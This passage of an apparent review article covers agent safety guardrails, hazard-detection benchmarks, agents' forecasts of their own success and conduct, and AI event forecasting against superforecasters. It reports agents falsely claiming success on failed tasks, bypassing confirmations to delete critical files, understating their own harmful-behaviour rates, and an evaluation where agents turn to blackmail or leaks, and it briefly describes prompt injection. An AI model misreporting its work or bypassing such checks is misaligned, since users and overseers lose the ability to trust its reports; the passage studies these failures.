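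One shopping example starts with seven items worth $469.89. The budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. The table shows the steps of an agent without the guardrail. If safety depends only on the total at checkout, the safety value at each step can be calculated from the prices.

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout | Safety value |
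|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

The cart is over budget throughout, so a rule based on the current total doesn't separate good removals from bad ones. The guardrail has to prevent the third removal, where the safety value turns negative. The trained guardrail kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without special training. Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model from Meta, did so from five.

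In a driving simulation where the agent reads a text description of nearby obstacles, the guardrail reached the goal in 77.3% of runs. A version with exact positions reached it in 85.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 39.5%. The guardrail's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which the guardrail's recovery steering failed, because it overestimated the guardrail's ability to recover.

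The method needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. A simulator can count collisions or dollars, but it can't easily determine whether a user will need an old file next year.

### Tests of hazard recognition

Two tests from 2024 influenced later tests of agents that use software tools. In R-Judge, models read records of agents at work and identify the risks. ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate the tools, so an agent can make dangerous mistakes without real consequences. According to *TRACE* (2026), many later tests mainly check whether a tool call obeys explicit constraints. *TRACE* looks for broader signs of danger in long runs.

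In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test whether a model stops an agent at the right moment. They generated 1,139 runs in which a danger develops over several turns, and marked the turn with the first sign of danger and the turn at which harm becomes irreversible. For example, an agent may find that files are tagged "critical asset", then later bypass the confirmation and delete them all. The model reads each run turn by turn and scores if it stops the agent between the two marks and names the right type of hazard. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, did this in 40.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro in 39.4%. On average, the models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in under 1%. But every run contains a hazard, so a model that always stops at the first turn would never be late, and the test can't measure how often a model would interrupt harmless work.

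Some models seem to react to alarming words. In one run, an autoclave, a pressurised steriliser, is set too hot, and the only signs are rising pressure and the sound of expanding metal. Smaller models missed the danger and often invented chemical hazards. Sun, Zhou and colleagues then replaced words such as "knife" and "steam" with neutral ones in all the runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this moved 115 early stops into the correct window, compared with 27 for the open model QwQ-32B. They conclude that the open models depend more on keywords. However, an early stop that disappears along with the word was probably caused by the word, and Gemini had more of those, so the counts could also mean that Gemini depends more on keywords.

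*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) starts from 157 R-Judge records and changes one feature at a time. In one record, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the agent finds a video editor running. In the altered version, it finds a monitor for an intensive care unit running instead. Each record stops at the critical decision, and the model under test writes the next thought and action. Three language models then judge whether the action is safe. In a validation sample, a panel of five agreed with people on 79% of verdicts, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

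The 20 models acted unsafely far less often when there was a safe way to carry out the request. The strongest general models did so in 5% to 7% of these cases, compared with 27% to 40% when there was no safe way and the agent had to refuse, ask or suggest something else. For other open models, the rates were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%. Small changes also led models to act unsafely. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. In one such case, models held back from sending customers' personal data to an outsider, but sent the same data once the user had approved the sharing in advance and gone offline.

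These tests concern accidents, and a good score on them may not carry over to attacks, because an attacker chooses wording that looks harmless. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, test for this. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers, in both hostile and ordinary situations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar weakness when users buried harmful requests in long stories. A judging model preferred their method's answers to those of three rival methods in 92% to 95% of comparisons on short, direct requests, but in only 52% to 61% on a test set that included the disguised requests.

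### Noticing a hazard and going ahead anyway

An agent may cause harm because it missed a hazard or because it saw the hazard and carried on. Better perception would help only in the first case. Lu and colleagues separate the two cases by varying how much they tell the agent. Their benchmark, IS-Bench, has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks in a physics simulator, where the agent sees camera images and chooses from 18 basic skills. The table shows results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

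| Instruction to the agent | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken before a risky step | Precautions taken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder about safety | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| List the risks first, then plan | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| Exact safety conditions given | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |

With only a general reminder, the agent usually remembered to turn off a stove but rarely cleared away the oil bottle beforehand. When Lu and colleagues gave it the exact conditions, it met about 91% of them overall. They conclude that the main problem is noticing hazards. That is probably right for these tasks, but that instruction also ordered the agent to meet the conditions, so part of the gain may come from the order rather than the information.

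Shang and colleagues grade the agent's written reasoning on a scale from not mentioning the risk to predicting its consequences. Unsafe actions most often occurred when the agent missed the risk and carried out the request, which agrees with the IS-Bench results. But when the small model Llama-3.1-8B predicted the consequences, about half of its actions were still unsafe. A similar failure occurred with the consequence search of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, when a user planning a robbery asked how long his cousin should wait in the car. The search correctly identified the people at risk, and the revised answer urged the user to reconsider but then advised him on the waiting time.

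### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A detector with 90% recall catches 18 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 9,980 harmless actions, it raises about 200 false alarms. Only 18 of about 218 alarms are real, a precision of about 8%. To make half the alarms real at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.18%.

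False alarms also add up over a task. If the 2% false alarm rate applies independently at each step, 64% of harmless 50-step tasks will trigger at least one.

A precision of 8% can still be good enough. At $2 per question and $10,000 per harmful deletion, asking about all 218 flagged actions costs $436 and prevents $180,000 of damage. The unflagged actions are a greater worry because two of the 9,782 are harmful. That is a risk of 0.0204%, just above the 0.02% threshold for asking, so the agent should ask about those too, and the detector saves the user no questions.

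This also assumes that the user reads each question. If the user approves half of them without reading, effective recall falls from 90% to 45%.

The benchmark scores can't be used directly in this calculation because PASTABench and AURA-Eval consist of risky situations. Precision in ordinary use depends on how often harm occurs there and how often the detector flags routine work.

### Hazards that no rule names

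All four methods can miss a hazard that the developers did not think of. Checking against written rules fails because no rule covers the hazard. A language model can identify a harm that no rule covers, but it is less likely to do so if the harm rarely appears in its training text.

ProbGuard's variables come from the definition of "unsafe", so it treats two states as identical if they differ only in some other way. Suppose half the directories an agent deletes have a backup and carry no risk, while deleting the others causes harm 4% of the time. If no variable records the backup, the chain assigns 2% to both. Recording more runs makes the 2% more precise but doesn't separate the two cases, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of variables. The shopping guardrail has the same limitation. Its margin depends only on price, so it would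 remove medicine the user needs if that kept the cart under $50.

In PASTABench, Gemini 3 Pro stopped the agent in time and named the exact type of hazard in 88.2% of runs that threatened money or digital property. In the "procedural safety gap" category, the 16 models tested scored between 0% and 32.6% on the same measure. Sun, Zhou and colleagues suggest that these hazards lie outside the well-represented safety categories. The researchers still had to describe these hazards in order to test for them. Lu and colleagues likewise drew up 30 safety principles for IS-Bench after discarding risks that were very rare or hard to simulate.

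A test tends to overstate a detector's recall when some harmful actions are unlabelled, because each one the detector misses is counted as a correct verdict of "safe". If a detector catches 18 of 20 labelled hazards, its measured recall is 90%. If the test also includes ten unlabelled hazards and the detector misses them all, its real recall is 18 out of 30, or 60%.

One partial remedy is to look for features that make many different harms worse. Shang and colleagues vary six: how harmful the direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action first, and whether anyone can undo it. An agent doesn't need to know what files are for to establish that deleting them is permanent and that nobody will review the deletion. In their tests, though, the models handled changes in review especially badly.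 When there was no safe way to carry out the request, they acted unsafely in 60% of those cases on average.

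## Predicting its own success or failure

A user who can't list every hazard can still ask an agent how likely it is to complete a task properly. If the estimate is low, the user could give the task to someone else, interrupt the work or check the result. But this only helps if the agent gives lower estimates for tasks it will fail than for tasks it will complete properly, and in most published tests the difference is small.

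### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether Anthropic's models could judge their own answers to questions. They defined P(True) as the probability a model gives that an answer it has already proposed is correct, and P(IK), short for "I know", as the probability it gives, before proposing an answer, that it will answer correctly. They trained models to estimate P(IK), taking the true value to be the share of correct answers among many attempts at the same question.

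The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A model trained on trivia to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, could also partly separate the arithmetic and coding questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its estimates on those questions were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also raised the concern, which later research has taken up, that a model might be learning how hard a question is for anyone rather than what it knows itself. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each predicted its own results only somewhat better than the other's.

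Success is harder to forecast on tasks with many steps. A model answering a trivia question sees the whole problem at the start, but an agent repairing software starts without having read most of the files. Its success depends on what those files contain, what its commands return and which approach it picks halfway through, so its probability of success changes with the information available at the time. The same agent may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

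### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues measured these forecasts at three stages. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success, so the forecaster had the same underlying abilities as the agent attempting the task.

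Before the attempt, the forecaster read the task and searched the code, but could not change or run anything. During the attempt, it read the record so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, although in real use nobody knows in advance how many steps an attempt will take. Afterwards, it read the finished patch (the set of code changes) and explored the altered code. In a variant of this last stage, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its numerical forecast.

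| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after, bug-finding | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, bug-finding | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
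| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after, bug-finding | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at the true rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Every average forecast is far too high, and every Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's. The errors are mostly overestimates. Of the forecasts for failed attempts, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%.

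The forecasters ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they knew less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that anyone could find the right name for the setting without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave it 82%, and the patch failed. All three models show this pattern, but 100 tasks are too few to establish it. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67, so even the better rankings are hard to distinguish from guessing.

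Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17% during the work, ending below its true success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Falling confidence was about as common in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures. A developer who stopped every attempt with falling confidence would therefore have stopped successful attempts too. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

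Asking a second model would not have helped much. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction in 87% of cases about whether an attempt would pass, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

In a repair to the OpenLibrary website, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition an 85% chance of working. A reviewer given the bug-finding prompt traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

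Lower forecasts are better calibrated when most attempts fail, whether or not the reviewer has found any bugs. To separate this effect from real bug-finding, the researchers compared how far the forecasts fell on good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on those that failed, so the prompt had only lowered its forecasts overall. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, improved calibration more, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But a constant forecast of 35% would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing good patches from bad. Platt scaling normally preserves the order of the forecasts, so it would not make the reviewer any better at picking out the bad patches.

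For the other two models, the prompt may have revealed real information. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between failed and successful patches is not statistically significant for either model.

### Deciding whether to try

An agent that may decline a task can use its forecast to avoid costly failures. Suppose success earns R and failure costs C. An agent with success probability p should accept if

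pR > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(R + C).

If an agent earns $1 for success and loses $3 for failure, it needs a 75% chance of success to break even. If it estimates its chance at 80% but the true figure is 50%, it accepts the task expecting to gain $0.20 on average, but loses $1 on average.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both the forecasts and the decisions. The researchers first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem first and then report the result as a forecast. All the models were overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction would lead to a very costly mistake. Most still did better than chance at ranking the problems they would solve above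 those they wouldn't. From weaker to stronger Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily and ranking appeared to improve. The researchers found neither trend in the Llama or GPT families. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy, than several Llama and GPT models.

Next, the researchers offered each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it accepted. Half the contracts were solvable, so accepting all of them earned nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn $0.50 per contract.

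After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. It did not get better at ranking contracts by how likely it was to succeed, but its ranking was already better than chance, so declining the contracts it rated lowest removed more failures than successes. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of feedback, barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%.

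Barkan and colleagues also found that each model's decisions almost always followed from its own estimates, with some aversion to risk, so the poor results came from inaccurate probability estimates. The test format probably helped, because each model wrote its estimate and decision in a single line. The link between estimates and decisions appears weaker in longer tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) points out that agents may recognise that a task can't be completed and carry on anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models often don't use signals about their own reliability to regulate what they do. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents frequently kept working on tasks made impossible by a missing tool, and the models that completed the most tasks were not always the best at noticing when a task was impossible.

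To give every model the same tasks, the researchers built the contracts mostly from problems that all the models had solved or all had failed. A model could therefore do well by estimating how hard a problem was in general, without any information about its own abilities.

### Revising the forecast along the way

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success after each one. Only four models, all from OpenAI, ranked their attempts by likelihood of success significantly better after finishing than after the first step, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, was the only one to become much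 less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which improved their ranking of tasks by likelihood of success. Their confidence on the failures then caught up, and the ranking ended up worse than at the start. Several of these models regained some of their ranking accuracy when the researchers asked them to reconsider the finished repair.

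Rising confidence in the Sonnet models seems to contradict the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.5, but the models, tasks and questions all differed. The Sonnet models judged their own work as they went along, while the Opus forecasts came from a separate reviewer prompted to look for signs of confusion. A running forecast may depend as much on the wording of the question as on the state of the work.

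Running forecasts are also easy to overrate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, built a predictor that used only the current step number and the length of the model's output. It reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86 in three text environments, because reaching a late step is often a sign of failure. In the same tests, the small Qwen model's stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.58. Barkan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing forecasts made at the same step.

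Hathidara also separates two abilities that a single AUROC mixes together. The first is knowing which tasks the agent tends to fail, which helps it decide whether to start. The second is telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which the agent needs to do to decide whether to abandon an attempt and try again. Training confidence against final outcomes mostly improved the model's knowledge of which tasks it would fail, and telling attempts apart remained difficult.

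### Reports of finished work

Many users never ask for a probability and just read the agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with the records in a simulated customer-service system. For example, an agent may announce a $686 refund that isn't in the database. Across eight model families, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Most tasks succeeded, so if every successful airline run also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of all airline success claims would be false.

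The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the device worked. This suggests that independent checks prevent false claims, but one such environment isn't enough to establish the cause.

Other language models were also poor judges of whether an agent had succeeded. Five models read the transcripts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when given the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

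### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. One of the few recent tests is *Blind Spots*, in which Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate, from the task description alone, their chance of completing tasks in a command-line terminal. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

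GLM-5.2 was clearly better calibrated than the models from Kaddour and colleagues, but it also succeeded far more often, which makes a forecaster that always gives high numbers look better. Its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. A constant forecast at its true success rate of 72.8% would have done better, scoring 0.20 or less.

Models with very different abilities can make the same forecast. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance that they would succeed in setting up a particular login system. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Suvarna and colleagues also had each model pick the most promising of 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task in the easier set. GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt 64.6% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 54.2%, compared with 42% for a random pick and 85% for a perfect judge.

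There is even less evidence on the leading closed models of autumn 2026. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents running on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they would need for a task. The agents mostly overestimated the time, whereas people tend to underestimate how long they need. Agents' errors about themselves are therefore not always optimistic, but a forecast of running time is weak evidence of whether the result will be right.

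### Predicting its own conduct

An agent could also forecast its own behaviour. A user might ask the agent whether it would ever delete a directory without checking for a backup, and rely on the answer when deciding what access to give it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such answers with nine published evaluations of behaviour, including lying under pressure, misusing tools and breaking a company's policies. Blandfort and Pawar used nine models and ran three of them both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objects. They then asked the model to predict these rates, and Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject.

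The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions follow the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they don't follow them at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
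| The model's record in other situations, read by the model | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, question about the model itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Yet models often did differ in their behavior, and on the evaluations of policy-breaking, up to about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Those evaluations were also the hardest test, because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction.

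Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On an evaluation of dangerous tool use, they understated their own rates by an average of 42 points. If an agent puts its chance of a reckless deletion at 0%, that estimate falls below any risk threshold, so it shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own success or failure, though the uncertainty interval is too wide to rule out a small improvement. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning. Testing models on newly written scenarios also worked poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14, although the correlation reached 0.56 on an evaluation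 where agents under pressure can resort to blackmail or leaks.

Some other studies find that a model's stated values predict what it does in particular settings, while others find persistent gaps between the two. According to Blandfort and Pawar, these studies lacked a comparison with predictions made without consulting the model, so even a good match could come from general knowledge about AI assistants. Their own study is also limited, because several of the large models behaved almost identically in every agent scenario, which left nothing to predict. In addition, a model that recognises a public test may behave differently in use.

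### Why failure is a poor stand-in for harm

If "success" means finishing the task without damaging anything, the probability of failure is an upper limit on the probability of harm, because every harm is also a failure. But that limit is rarely low enough to be useful. An agent that correctly forecasts a 1% chance of failure could still have a 1% chance of destroying the user's data, which is 50 times the 0.02% threshold for deleting "old-runs" without asking.

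Most benchmarks define success more narrowly and lack even this limit. A software test checks whether the repair works, but not what else the agent deleted. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the recorded successes on an earlier version of the customer-service tasks broke the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. Conversely, many failures are harmless, such as a patch that fails its tests and never reaches users.

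A forecast of failure is most useful when the failure itself causes harm. For example, if an agent copies files to a new disk and someone then wipes the old one, any files the agent missed are lost. Otherwise, forecasts of failure and forecasts of harm need separate evidence, and evidence about harm is much harder to collect. In a sample of 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had between 65 and 78 failures per model to compare with the forecasts. If harm occurs once in 5,000 tasks, a sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing no harmful cases.

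## How well language models forecast events in the world

Events outside an agent's control can also make its plan fail. Suppose it deletes "old-runs" because an online backup service holds a copy. If the service closes before anyone needs the files, the user loses them. Forecasts of such events have a much better record than agents' forecasts of their own success. In several public tests in 2026, the best systems built on language models were about as accurate as very good human forecasters.

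### From a question to a probability

A language model can immediately answer whether the backup service will close within a year, but it has no information about events after its training. Forecasting systems therefore add several steps around the model.

The system first splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the company is losing money and whether a buyer would keep the service running. It turns these into search queries, reads the results and discards old or irrelevant pages. Then it looks for a base rate. If 8 of 200 comparable services closed in a typical year, it starts from 4%. News of large layoffs might raise the estimate to 6%.

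Finally, the system makes several forecasts and combines them. Say five runs return 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 40%, because the last run confused the company with another of the same name. The error raises the mean to 12.4%, but the median is 6%. Cassi AI's system, which led a major ranking in July 2026, follows roughly this sequence, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In that system, several models make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and sets the final number.

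Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a simpler version for comparison. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, each of Metaculus's own bots (automated forecasters) searches for news once and usually answers the same prompt five times. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to "yes", and one that leads to "no".

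Forecasting systems do much better when they can search for information. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites a live test in which a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score 3.6 times as high without search (lower scores are better). Systems that search again after reading the first results also do better than those that search once. In a survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, 40% of the 15 highest-placed prize winners calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. This is only a correlation, and careful bot makers probably do other things well too.

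These extra steps seem to matter more than they used to. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

Some of the remaining errors are simple mistakes. Bots have treated open questions as already settled and given near-certain answers, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because it got the units wrong. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, adds that agents can't read some web pages that people can and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. But it also describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and estimates that a model can do a week of the writer's research in half an hour.

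### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions about future events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents corresponds to a probability of about 36%.

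Language models are compared with a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In the first comparison, on 200 questions, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (p = 0.01). In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

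A high p-value does not establish that two forecasters are equally good. With few questions or very noisy scores, a real difference can look like chance. The institute therefore says that its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the uncertainty intervals overlap substantially.

Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions favour machines, which can quickly look up a long series and calculate how often it rose or fell. In an early ranking of dataset questions only, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

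The human forecasts date from 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts each score for question difficulty to compare them, but warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results yet.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* also objected that the test compares a single model with the median of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This put the AI side at a disadvantage in earlier rounds, but it matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

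### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim within days. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the institute compared constantly improving software with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

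It also doubts that market questions differ so much from dataset questions. The institute's examples include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records are useful for both kinds of question.

Its strongest point is that a model could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price with small changes. The questions include the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

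Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low nineties and the AI briefly fell below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, which gave the superforecasters a perfect score for that meeting, but a forecaster who always answers 100% would have earned the same score, and the test covered only about a dozen decisions.

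In November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* reported a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for market prices, with one result still assumed. Iowa accounts for about two fifths of that gap, because the superforecasters gave the eventual winner there a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. Races on the same day also share national trends, so these 16 results provide less evidence than 16 unrelated events would.

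The company has an obvious interest in showing that human forecasters are still ahead, but its objection to the 2024 baseline is correct. The institute makes the same point in its caveats.

### Forecasts compared with the market price

A pseudonymous forum post (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*) used 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts to examine how much forecasters add to a market price they can see. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed, but the post describes its method in detail.

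ForecastBench already measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own squared error, using the price on the day the forecast is due. Subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's gives a difference d, which is negative if the forecaster did better. The published score, called the Brier Index, is

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. Higher is better. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so d = −0.0173. With C = 0.0769 in August 2026, their index is 75.6.

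The formula gives the score of someone who only copies prices. The table gives Dominus's figures for market questions in August 2026. The two rows for ForecastBench's own models show medians over its test runs.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, no price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
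| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have done better by repeating the market price than by reasoning about it. Without the price, they did barely better than a forecaster who answers 50% every time. Those models could not search for news, so their results are weak evidence of how well a full forecasting system would perform.

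Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market's due-date price by more than chance could explain. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, a test that produces a false winner 2.5% of the time would produce about 13 among 527 entries that were exactly as good as the market. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%.

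Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) have the two clearest results. Dominus argues that testing these two separately is fair because others had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it led the same ranking, partly on the same questions, so the system's p-value probably overstates the evidence.

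The due-date price is hard to beat because it includes ten days of news that the price in the prompt lacks, although a system with web access could look up the newer price. An entry might improve on the price it received and still fail to beat the later one. Half the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. The result therefore doesn't rule out that some systems have skill beyond the market, but it does show that a high rank on market questions is weak evidence of how a system would do without a market.

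Dominus also found that published scores from different dates aren't directly comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported in April that superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C and lowered the index for both people and AI systems. This change of scale doesn't explain why an AI system now ranks first. If April's best AI had kept the same difference d from the market, its index in August would have been about 72, still behind the superforecasters. Cassi's system overtook them because its d was better than theirs.

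### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

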